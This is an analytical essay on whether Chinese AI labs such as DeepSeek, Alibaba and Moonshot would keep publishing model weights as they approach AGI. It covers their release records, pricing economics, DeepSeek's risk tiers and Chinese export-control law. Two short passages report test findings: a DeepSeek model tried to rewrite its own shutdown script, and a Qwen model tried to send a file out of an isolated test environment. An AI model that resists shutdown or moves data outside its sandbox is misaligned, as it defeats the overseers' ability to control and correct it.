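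The clearest gap between statement and release came in November 2024, when DeepSeek put a preview of its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, on its chat site and said open models were coming soon. It never published R1-Lite, but two months later it published a stronger model, R1. Most developers would count that as keeping the promise.

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. Liang's July 2024 answer didn't commit him to this, since a company can publish weights and keep its serving software private. Brand and Lambert think DeepInfer is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than the free alternatives, and they say no leading lab had shared such a tool before. They cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on tokens served with it. Other hosts can now use DeepInfer to lower their costs and compete with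 DeepSeek on price.

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, explained the decision at the Wuzhen conference in November. He said that DeepSeek was competing against time rather than other developers, and that it was natural to publish a better method at once. "When AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it," he said, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. Like the pledge Liang reportedly made to investors, this is a reason to share work on the way to AGI, but not necessarily to release AGI itself, and people might still care very much whether they could download it.

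### Does DeepSeek run the model it publishes?

Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek does not publish a slightly worse model and deploy a better one. Outsiders can check part of this by running the published weights on their own machines, sending the same prompts to DeepSeek's API, and comparing the answers. They would need several answers to each prompt, because a model's output is partly random and identical copies often produce different text. A statistical test can then assess whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

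Irena Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 of 31 gave detectably different answers. A mismatch doesn't prove that a company is hiding a better model, because the company may have compressed the model to save money, which usually makes the answers slightly worse.

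Safety filters complicate the comparison between DeepSeek's released weights and its hosted service. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate an updated model, V4-Pro-0813. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Liang's statement could be true of the weights even if the service behaved quite differently. A tester would do better to compare the two on harmless prompts, which the filters are less likely to affect.

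DeepInfer makes the test easier because outsiders can now run DeepSeek's own software, which rules out software differences as an innocent cause of a mismatch. They still can't see which version DeepSeek runs on its servers or test a model that only its researchers use. Being unable to test internal models may matter more as AI does more of the research, because Liang wants DeepSeek's models to be useful to its own developers first.

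The risk policy DeepSeek published and removed in December 2026 would change the practice Liang described. Under the policy, the company would approve a model separately for its own service and for download, so it could sell access while withholding the weights. It would compare each model with its competitors in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

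- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open model in that area. DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and consider releasing it in stages. Its ethics committee must also approve.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin.

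DeepSeek would not have to publish the full analysis for an L3 model, as ChinaTechNews points out, so outsiders could not check whether the margin was sufficient.

赵鹏超 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that "loss of control" includes creating or improving AI systems autonomously. Liang called this ability self-iteration and wants DeepSeek to reach it. If DeepSeek reached it before the American labs, or at the same time, its model would fall under the policy's strictest rule. The policy would still allow DeepSeek to publish the model, but publication would no longer be the default.

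### Alibaba's open Qwen and closed Max

Alibaba publishes many small and medium Qwen models, but it has offered its largest models, the Max line, only as a service for most of that line's history.

Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max on the day of Wu's speech in September 2025, but later announcements confirm that it did not publish the weights. On 3 August 2026, it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week. *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026) describes this as the first open release of a Max model. Alibaba published the weights late on 12 August. *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also calls the release a first, and adds that the version on Alibaba's cloud was based on the published weights but had extra features for commercial use.

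For three months, anyone could download Alibaba's flagship. On 16 November, Alibaba replaced it with Qwen4-Max and kept the new model's weights closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model whose weights Alibaba published. Alibaba's launch post did not mention publishing the Qwen4-Max weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba could still publish them, but this time it has not said it will.

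钛媒体 reported in *阿里正式发布Qwen4* that Alibaba had promised to open-source the small and medium Qwen4 models one after another. By 4 December it had open-sourced Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion, nearly 70 times as many.

Safety concerns do not explain the decision very well. Alibaba said it had removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and had added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. 观察者网 described Alibaba's efforts to weaken its models' hacking skills as a way to reduce the risks of publishing weights, and Alibaba would have had less reason to do this if it planned to withhold them. In October, as Stan recounts, the AI company Cohere had reported that another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a Beijing server during Cohere's isolated testing. That may have made Alibaba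 more cautious, but it kept publishing other Qwen models.

Qwen4-Max also wasn't clearly ahead of models people could already download. Stan notes that it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba's launch. One benchmark can't show how dangerous a model is, but a company worried mainly about adding to the risk from open models would have less reason to withhold a model weaker than those already available.

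A commercial reason for keeping Qwen4-Max's weights private is more plausible. Once a model's weights are public, other hosts can sell it for less than its developer does. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba gets all the sales, which suits a company that now has a division for selling tokens. Alibaba did not raise the price, though. It charges foreign customers $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, and *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it charged $2 for Qwen3.8-Max.

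The launches don't contradict what Wu said in 2025. He called openness a strategy for Qwen but never said that it covered every model, and Alibaba withheld its largest one the same day. "Open-sourcing Qwen" did not include the best Qwen model at the time. It briefly did in August 2026, but no longer did in November. All three launches fit a narrower reading of his statement, that Alibaba will keep publishing Qwen models and decide each time whether to publish the largest one.

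Qwen4-Max is harder to reconcile with Joe Tsai's statement at Wuzhen that only open source can spread AI, because Alibaba launched it as a closed model 13 days later. Tsai might reply that opening the smaller models is enough to spread AI, but then his argument gives Alibaba no reason to open-source its most capable system.

### Twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published Kimi K2's weights on the day the model launched, in July 2025. A year later, it published K3's weights 11 days after launch. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November.

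Constantin reports that removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up some capability in order to publish the model but accepted most of the added risk, since anyone can now download a model that is much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

K3.1 Pro is also good evidence that Moonshot opens its best work. On 3 December it was the strongest open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

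A 12-day delay makes little difference to developers. It gives Moonshot a short period as the only seller and perhaps time to help hosting companies prepare. The same delay could matter much more with a model that does AI research, because its owner could use those days to build the next model with it.

### The delays of spring 2026

In early April 2026 several companies were holding back open-source releases of new models. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), an article on the website AI Productivity, listed six such models, from MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. All four companies had said in similar words that they were still improving the models and would open them eventually. The article suggested three explanations: pressure from regulators, a shared conclusion that publishing flagship models was no longer worthwhile, or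 a coordinated pause. It offered no direct evidence for any of them.

The releases that followed are evidence against a general order from Beijing. DeepSeek published V4 weeks later, on 24 April. Zhang reported that in August Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax announced plans to open a new model. By October Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, and Xiaomi had published MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Brand and Lambert then ranked as the top open model on Artificial Analysis's list. Xiaomi also released a detailed technical report and some of its training environments, which is rare for a model of that size.

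Most of these models were newer than the ones on the April list, so a company could have resumed publishing without ever releasing the model it had delayed. Still, at least two Chinese labs, Zhipu and Xiaomi, were not giving up on open flagships in April. It was too early then to conclude that Alibaba was, but Qwen4-Max has since made that more plausible.

### The other firms' record, and the missing case

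| Firm and model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | Withheld |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Published after 9 days |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Withheld at launch, with no promise to publish |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Published at launch |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Published after 11 days |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Published after 12 days |
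| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Published at launch |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.1 | By early April 2026 | Held back at first, with a promise to publish |
| MiniMax, M2.7 | By early April 2026 | Held back at first, with a promise to publish |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | Published after about three and a half months |
| Tencent, Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | Published at launch |
| ByteDance, Seed-OSS | August 2025 | Published at launch; it sold its larger Doubao models only as a service |

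Baidu's and Tencent's records are more mixed than their single rows in the table suggest. Meinhardt and colleagues say Baidu has opened "some of" its flagship models. Tencent launched Hunyuan TurboS in early 2025 only as a service.

Each company's past releases are a reasonable guide to whether it will publish its next ordinary models. I expect DeepSeek and Moonshot to publish theirs and Alibaba to publish its smaller ones.

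The release record is a much poorer guide to AGI, the most important case, because by the usual definition no company has yet had an AGI to release. Wu reportedly said in November 2025 that AGI already existed, and by his standard Alibaba has published one AGI and withheld another. Neither table includes a Chinese company with the best model in the world either, though that is a less distant prospect. Every open flagship listed here came from a company that was behind the American leaders, and Yang argued in 2024 that such companies have the least to lose by publishing. Their releases are therefore as consistent with Yang's argument as with a sincere commitment to openness.

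### What became of "no financing plans"

Liang's statements about funding can also be checked against later events. In the July 2024 interview in which he said DeepSeek would not go closed-source, he said it had no financing plans "in the short term". He said the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China was the problem, and money never had been. In May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 40% of that himself, according to The Lowdown, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works.

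Taken literally, his 2024 statement covered only his short-term plans, and 22 months is a long time in AI, so he broke no promise. He had never objected to investors on principle, since he was looking for funders in 2023. He could have meant what he said in 2024 and changed his mind when circumstances changed.

But a reader in 2024 could fairly have taken more than that from Liang's answer, because the reason he gave, that money was not holding DeepSeek back, made the company sound unusually free of investors' demands. By 2026, in The Lowdown's translation of the leaked transcript, he was telling investors that DeepSeek was "at bottom" a company that had to survive, and that in the worst case it could live as a listed company by selling API access. It is unclear from the transcript why the old reason no longer applied. At one point Liang says DeepSeek doesn't have the capital to pay for enough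 high-quality labelled data, but later he says that the real limit on labelling is time, and that existing capital is enough to expand as fast as possible.

Liang's position on money changed when DeepSeek's situation did, and his 2026 remark that he saw no benefit in closing the models could change in the same way. His July 2024 answer on openness is firmer because he did not qualify it with "in the short term". If DeepSeek closed its flagship model, he could not say that the period he had in mind was over.

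## Whether firms would still gain from openness at AGI

If DeepSeek built an AGI, Liang's reasons for openness would matter more than his past wording. His most precise reason is a calculation he gave investors in May 2026 to show that openness doesn't hurt the business.

### The ten-month rule

DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a new batch of servers pays for itself in ten months, according to Li and Wen's extracts from the leaked transcript. Liang called this a reasonable profit and said it came to about six times the cost. Servers that earn back their price every ten months bring in six times their cost over five years and 3.6 times over three. Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang said that Nvidia's chips last about five years and Huawei's at most three.

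Suppose DeepSeek spends 100 million yuan on servers and takes in 10 million a month. A rival downloads the same weights and charges the same prices, but runs the model less efficiently, so it needs more servers for the same traffic.

| Rival's costs compared with DeepSeek's | Spent on servers (million yuan) | Months to earn it back | Left after three years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
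| The same | 100 | 10 | 260 | 500 |
| Twice | 200 | 20 | 160 | 400 |
| Four times | 400 | 40 | −40 | 200 |
| Six times | 600 | 60 | −240 | 0 |
| Eight times | 800 | 80 | −440 | −200 |

So the rival makes money over five years only if its costs are less than six times DeepSeek's. Liang claimed that his prices leave independent hosts no profit. In Huxiu's copy of the transcript, he guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be "several times" (好几倍) higher than DeepSeek's, which may not be enough to eliminate their profit. A host with four times DeepSeek's costs would still make a profit over five years, but it would take 40 months to get its money back in a market where prices keep falling. Most companies would probably decline, so Liang may be roughly right in practice, although his claim is too strong as arithmetic.

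He also described a case in which openness would hurt DeepSeek. If DeepSeek wanted to earn a hundred times its costs, a host with costs twenty times as high could undercut it and still make a large profit. Once the weights are public, a developer can't charge much more than it costs the next-best host to run the model. So openness is harmless only while DeepSeek wants to charge less than that anyway, which is the condition Liang attached.

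His calculation covers only hardware, leaving out electricity, buildings, staff and idle servers, and it assumes prices hold for years. It also leaves out research, a serious omission because DeepSeek has to recover the cost of training from its margin, while a host that downloads the weights pays nothing towards it. Liang did think the margin could be large enough. According to Huxiu's summary, recurring revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's expenses, including research. The sixfold figure is also plausible. ChinaTalk cites DeepSeek's own calculation from February 2025, which put R1's API income at $562,027 on an average day with a profit margin of 545%, meaning income was about six and a half times cost.

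Liang said that customers would use almost as much if DeepSeek doubled its prices, so its income would nearly double. By his account, DeepSeek is already forgoing income. He attributed this to his preference for restraint, not to openness, but openness would make it harder for DeepSeek to raise its prices. At double the price, even the host in the last row of the table would make money over five years.

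Liang's argument depends on other hosts being much less efficient than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has since weakened that protection by letting them use DeepInfer. A host that used it to cut its costs to one and a half times DeepSeek's would earn back what it spent on servers in 15 months at current prices, and could afford to charge less. Sharing DeepInfer suggests that Liang meant it when he said he wanted others to run the models well. It also leaves DeepSeek less room to raise its prices without losing customers to other hosts.

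### The same sum with a much more valuable model

An AGI could probably command a much higher price, because customers would compare it with the cost of employing someone. As an invented example, suppose an hour of an AGI's work costs DeepSeek 10 yuan in hardware and replaces an hour of an engineer's work that costs 300. If DeepSeek had the only such model and kept it closed, it might charge 200 yuan. If it published the weights and the best competing host could run them for 40 yuan, DeepSeek could not charge much more than 40, so openness would cost it up to 160 yuan for every hour sold.

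If two other labs had models as good as DeepSeek's, competition would push the price down even if all three kept their models closed. DeepSeek would then lose much less by publishing its model. How much a lab loses by publishing therefore depends heavily on whether others have caught up.

Liang expects that someone will always catch up with the leader. He told the investors that a company aiming to take 5% of the world's GDP would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share became too small to survive on. In The Lowdown's translation, he says that model companies won't make "windfall profits" because only time and cost separate them. This is a reasonable view of the long run, but the company willing to take 1% first needs a good enough model, and until it has one, the leader can charge what it likes. Liang's argument gives a lab little reason to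 publish in the months before a rival catches up.

### A model worth more in use than in sale

Liang told the investors that the first aim of DeepSeek's models is "that we find them useful", in The Lowdown's translation. He called this the fastest route to AGI, since a model that helps DeepSeek's developers lets them build the next one sooner. He said AI was already very useful for this, though only when working with people, and that progress might become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. When an investor asked about AGI and robots, he said he would want an AGI without a body to build the next version of the model.

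A lab can profit from a model by selling access to it or by using it to get ahead of competitors. Publishing the weights affects both. Suppose a new model lets DeepSeek do a year's research in six months. Keeping the model private would let DeepSeek gain on every competitor for as long as the advantage lasts, while publishing the weights would speed up its competitors' research too.

Those with more chips would speed up more, because they could run more copies. Huxiu's summary puts DeepSeek's computing power in May at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, an order of magnitude less than the American leaders had. If one AI researcher needed ten chips, DeepSeek could run 2,000 of them and an American lab could run 20,000. DeepSeek would have built the better researcher and still fallen behind. (This doesn't apply to today's models, because an American lab that already has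 a stronger model of its own gains little from DeepSeek's.)

Liang might be willing to publish a model that speeds up everyone's research. He said that if a competitor could not reproduce DeepSeek's work, he would explain how to do it. A founder who cared more about AGI existing than about who built it would have a good reason to publish. But his investors bought shares in DeepSeek, and publishing could shorten its lead over other labs. Liang told them that time is one of the few things that will separate the labs in the end.

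A lab in this position could also delay a release without breaking its word. Liang said that the model DeepSeek publishes is the same as the one it deploys for customers. That would still be true if DeepSeek finished training a model in January, let only its own researchers use it until July, and then opened the API and published the weights on the same day. By July, the researchers might have used the model to build its successor, which they could keep to themselves until the following January. Outsiders would then always be one generation behind.

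A lab can also sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that until the weights came out, the model was "open-weight" only in intention. If AI made research three times as fast, a six-month delay would cover as much progress as a year and a half does at today's pace.

Judging by these incentives alone, a lab is more likely to delay publishing its AGI than to keep it secret permanently. Once a successor is in use, the old model is worth less to the lab, which can again get credit for openness while giving up little. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of when firms publish their models, describes a similar choice between opening a model permanently and keeping it proprietary for an additional period. A lab unsure what its AGI was worth would have reason to wait, because it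 could still open the model later but couldn't undo a release.

### Do firms publish only while they are behind?

Many observers have a simpler explanation for Chinese openness. A company that is behind can't charge much for its model, so it gives the model away to gain users and attention, while a company that is ahead can sell its model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* made this case in April 2026, after Alibaba and Zhipu had each launched new models without publishing the weights. It said that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. Chinese labs had won a following with open models that were worse than the best American ones, but now they needed money. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

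*Open Sourcing GPTs* provides some statistical support for this by comparing major releases with their scores on a common benchmark. A model that beat the best existing open model by 10 points out of 100 was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were also less likely than others to publish their models. The analysis shows only a tendency, and it dates from January 2025, before most of the releases that made Chinese labs known for openness.

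The releases of autumn 2026 don't fit the simplest version of the argument. Moonshot published the strongest model in China, while Alibaba kept a weaker one, Qwen4-Max, closed. ChinaTalk had also doubted that even an excellent DeepSeek V4 would change the economics for other labs, but Zhipu and Alibaba both published large models again within months.

What a company sells besides its models may explain the difference better than its rank does. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, for which having the best model is the business goal, with Meta, for which a model can be a tool for other businesses. In November, however, Moonshot was more open than Alibaba, even though Moonshot sells little except its models. Perhaps Alibaba can sell a closed model more easily because it already has many cloud customers, while Moonshot still needs the attention that open models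 bring. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* (2026), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, cites Moonshot technicians who told its writer that the research team favoured open models and the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones.

A better version of the argument is that a company opens its model when the attention is worth more than the sales it gives up. This fits Moonshot today, as well as Yang's 2024 view that a company with a leading model would be unwise to open it.

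The Strategist reports that in May 2025 Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", which together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. He was interpreting Xi Jinping's ideas for a Party readership, so he may not have been describing Zhipu's plans. Still, a company that followed his advice could keep an AGI closed and open-source all its less capable models.

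### How close the open models are

How far open models lag behind closed ones therefore matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

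Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This suggests that some open models look better on public tests than they are. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months.

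Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters most for AGI, since a lab that uses its best model internally for months will be further ahead than it appears.

By one ranking, the gap between the best open and closed models nearly closed in October. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at 55, above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It forecast that publishing the model's weights would cut the gap from 12 points to 3 (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Moonshot did publish them, which is the best evidence against the view that Chinese labs will close their models as soon as they get near the top. But Moonshot was still not first, and closed competitors of similar quality limited what it could charge.

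If this argument is right, a Chinese lab that took the lead would start to withhold its best model. The first sign would probably be a longer delay between selling access to a model and publishing it, since a lab can extend that delay without announcing a change of policy. The lab might also adopt a stricter licence. K3's licence already lets Moonshot ask large hosting businesses for a share of their income, which would loosen the price ceiling in Liang's calculation.

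This test may not come soon. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured the gap that day at 93 days. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests the gap could persist because closed labs may be able to keep training their models on feedback from users, which he calls the first clear technical area they can dominate. If AGI comes through continual learning, as Liang expects, a lab would lose little by publishing a copy of its weights, because the copy would soon be out of date.

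### Reasons to publish that might last

Good open models help a lab recruit by showing researchers what it can do. Tiezhen Wang, an open-source specialist, says in the interview *Can open-source beat OpenAI?* that new labs publish to build a reputation, because otherwise they struggle to hire the best people. DeepSeek no longer has that problem, but Liang says that openness also keeps his staff together. For now he depends heavily on them; he told investors that half of the core researchers were labelling data.

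The need to keep researchers would probably remain a reason for openness until AI could do most of the research, and then weaken quickly. Once the model could develop its own successor, Liang would need the team less, and losing people who objected to a closed model would matter less. The researchers would have the most influence in the years before that. If enough of them would leave over secrecy, Liang might have to promise to publish the AGI to keep the team he needed to build it.

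**Adoption abroad.** *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which cheap open models win users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. A speaker at the Brookings Institution likewise attributes the spread of Chinese models to near-frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Luong also expects the use of Chinese models in factories and robots to produce data that American labs can't easily get. An AGI might still need such data, so firms could still gain from openness in this way.

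A lab can get most of the benefits of openness without publishing its best model. A factory can use a smaller open model. A cheap service can also win users, and Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 before anyone could download it. Open weights matter most to foreign customers who won't send their data to a Chinese company, and many of them would settle for last year's model. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. If it was necessity, a lab in the lead would have less reason to keep releasing its models openly.

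Wu's comparison of Qwen with Android assumes that free models bring paying customers to Alibaba's cloud. Baidu has a similar reason to open its models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Baidu can attract developers and lower costs by linking those models to its own chips and software. An AGI would create enormous demand for computing, and a cloud company could profit from that even if the model were free.

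Giving models away helps a cloud company when it has spare machines and too few customers. With an AGI, it would more likely have too few machines, and it could earn more from each machine by offering a model that no other cloud had.

A shortage of chips would reduce what a lab loses by publishing its weights, but not to zero. If DeepSeek had enough chips to meet only a tenth of demand, publishing would lose it no customers, since it could not have served the others anyway. It would still lose income, because customers would bid up the price of its limited supply while the model stayed closed, and the price would fall once other hosts could run it. In May, Liang thought that demand, not computing power, limited sales to businesses at the current level of technology. With an AGI, computing power would probably become the limit.

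A shortage of chips would also force companies to choose between serving customers and doing research. If DeepSeek decided that every chip was worth more in research, it would stop selling the model and so would lose no sales by publishing it. Its only remaining commercial reason for secrecy would be that publishing would help competitors, though with a self-improving model that might be the most important reason anyway.

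Firms would probably also benefit less from outside contributions. *Open Sourcing GPTs* models a firm that opens its weights partly because other people improve them. If the firm has large enough resources of its own, those improvements are insignificant to it. A lab with thousands of AI systems doing research day and night would be in much the same position.

### Danger as a reason to withhold

A leader might also withhold an AGI because it was too dangerous to release. ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting. It suggested that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over, but also that Liang may worry less about where the race leads. A meeting with investors is an odd place to raise the subject, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. But the case for openness he presented there did not account for misuse or loss of control.

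Open release already creates security risks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update (listed in its *Open-weight models*). A published fix reveals the flaw, which attackers can exploit until the update arrives. Nobody can cut off an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 at home. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training for similar reasons, and Maier considers it unusually frank about doing so.

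Once a leading lab had AGI, safety and profit would both be reasons to keep the weights private, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which one motivated the lab. How the lab used the model might help them judge. Keeping the weights private protects against criminals who would download them, but does much less to protect against a model that escapes control while doing research inside the company. If a lab said it was withholding an AGI for fear of losing control, while running thousands of copies to build the next one, there would be good reason to doubt that safety was its main concern.

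## Whether a firm could keep its promise against the state

Suppose DeepSeek built an AGI, Liang still wanted to publish it, and officials told him not to. None of the main laws they could cite mentions model weights, but several are broad enough to cover them. The government can also pressure a founder without citing a law.

| Power | Provision | Does it plainly cover putting weights online? | Exemption for published material |
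|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law (2020) | Articles 2 and 12 | No, but the ministry could apply it to a particular model | None |
| Catalogue of restricted technology exports | Entries on AI interfaces, recommendation algorithms and finding software flaws | Not in the 2025 version; the October 2026 draft would cover the largest models | None in the 2025 version; the draft leaves out weights that are already public |
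| Generative AI measures (2023) | Articles 2 and 17 | No, they cover services to the public in mainland China | None, but publishing alone seems to fall outside them |
| National Security Law (2015) | Article 59 | No, but it allows reviews of key technologies | None |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Article 7 | No, it requires help with intelligence work | None |
| Company Law (revised 2023) | Article 18 | No, it gives the Party a presence in firms | Not relevant |

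### Export control

The Export Control Law is the state's most direct way to block an open release. Article 2, in the English text in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), covers goods, technologies and services related to national security, along with technical data about them. It counts both sending a controlled item out of China and providing one to a foreigner as exports. Hugging Face is an American site, so a company that uploads weights there arguably does both.

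The law applies only to controlled items, so the Commerce Ministry would first have to place the model under control. The dual-use rules, in force since December 2024 and translated in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), define dual-use items as those with civilian uses that also have military uses or add to military potential. An AGI would surely qualify. The ministry could add a class of models to its control list. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, it could also temporarily control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time, and extend the control twice.

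The ministry could stop the release of a single model more quickly, by sending the company a letter and without announcing any policy on open models. Under Article 12 of the law, a company needs a licence to export even an unlisted item once the authorities have notified it that the item may endanger national security.

Giving the model away would not exempt a lab from the dual-use rules, which count transfers through "donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance, and other means". The lab couldn't rely on the model being public either. American export rules exclude freely available software, and European rules have a similar exception, but inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026) finds no equivalent in either Chinese text. Official guidance suggests there is no such exception. Fieldfisher's *China's export controls white paper* says the guidance gives releasing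 controlled technical information at a trade show as an example of an export to foreigners.

The licences don't suit open releases. One kind lets a company export a specific item once to a single user. The other covers repeated exports for up to three years, but the ministry expects fairly fixed customers. For both, the applicant must submit documents certifying who will use the item and for what, and a lab that publishes weights can't know either. The ministry also has 45 working days to decide, about nine weeks, and longer if it consults experts or needs the State Council's approval. For comparison, Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after 14 weeks. Listing frontier models as dual-use items would amount to a ban on open release unless the ministry made a special arrangement, which the rules allow.

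### The catalogue and the TikTok sale

The catalogue that the October 2026 draft would extend is a separate instrument. China published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

The 2020 revision shows how the catalogue can stop a particular deal. That August, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and ByteDance began talking to buyers. On 28 August the Chinese ministries issued their first revision in 12 years. It restricted technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which covered TikTok's most valuable asset, its algorithm, without naming the company. The ministries may have started work on the revision before Trump's order, but its timing and wording fit the TikTok sale very well. Cui Fan, a professor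 of international trade, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should study the new list and consider whether to suspend its talks. ByteDance said it would comply, and no sale followed that year. When a deal for the American business closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20% and reportedly licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

The entry remains in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), and some nearby entries could cover language models. The catalogue restricts "AI interactive interface technology" for Chinese and minority languages, which on a broad reading might include any Chinese-language chatbot. It has also restricted technology for discovering software vulnerabilities since 2020. Chinese labs have published many models that can converse in Chinese and find bugs, so the ministries evidently have not read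 the entries that way, though they could start to without amending the catalogue.

It was less clear whether publishing counted as an export under the rules behind the catalogue. An older text, WIPO's *Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration*, defines exports as transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload isn't obviously any of these. But CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control*, a legal guide, says that licensing software copyright or even a published patent to a foreigner counts as an export. The MIT licence is a copyright licence offered to everyone, including foreigners. The export draft of October 2026 would largely settle the question, since it would require a company to get an automatic licence before publishing a new restricted model. The ministry could later make that licence harder to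 get.

### Services, security agencies and Party branches

China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, are less relevant to open weights. Article 2 applies them to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop the technology without offering it there. Uploading weights to a foreign site is not such a service. But DeepSeek also runs a chatbot in China, and Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. The internet regulator could delay or suspend the chatbot if the company published something it shouldn't have.

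The National Security Law is broader and vaguer. Article 59 requires the state to set up reviews of key technologies and other activities that may affect national security. It would provide a legal basis for reviewing frontier models before release, but it doesn't require labs to submit them. The law on state secrets is more direct, since it covers secret matters in science and technology. If officials classified an AGI under it, anyone who published the weights could go to prison.

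Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. The law is much better suited to obtaining a model than to stopping its release. Intelligence agencies could ask DeepSeek for a private copy of any AGI it built and forbid the company to mention the request. If they also blocked publication, the state would have the AGI and the public would not, which is close to the opposite of what Liang said in 2023 that he wanted.

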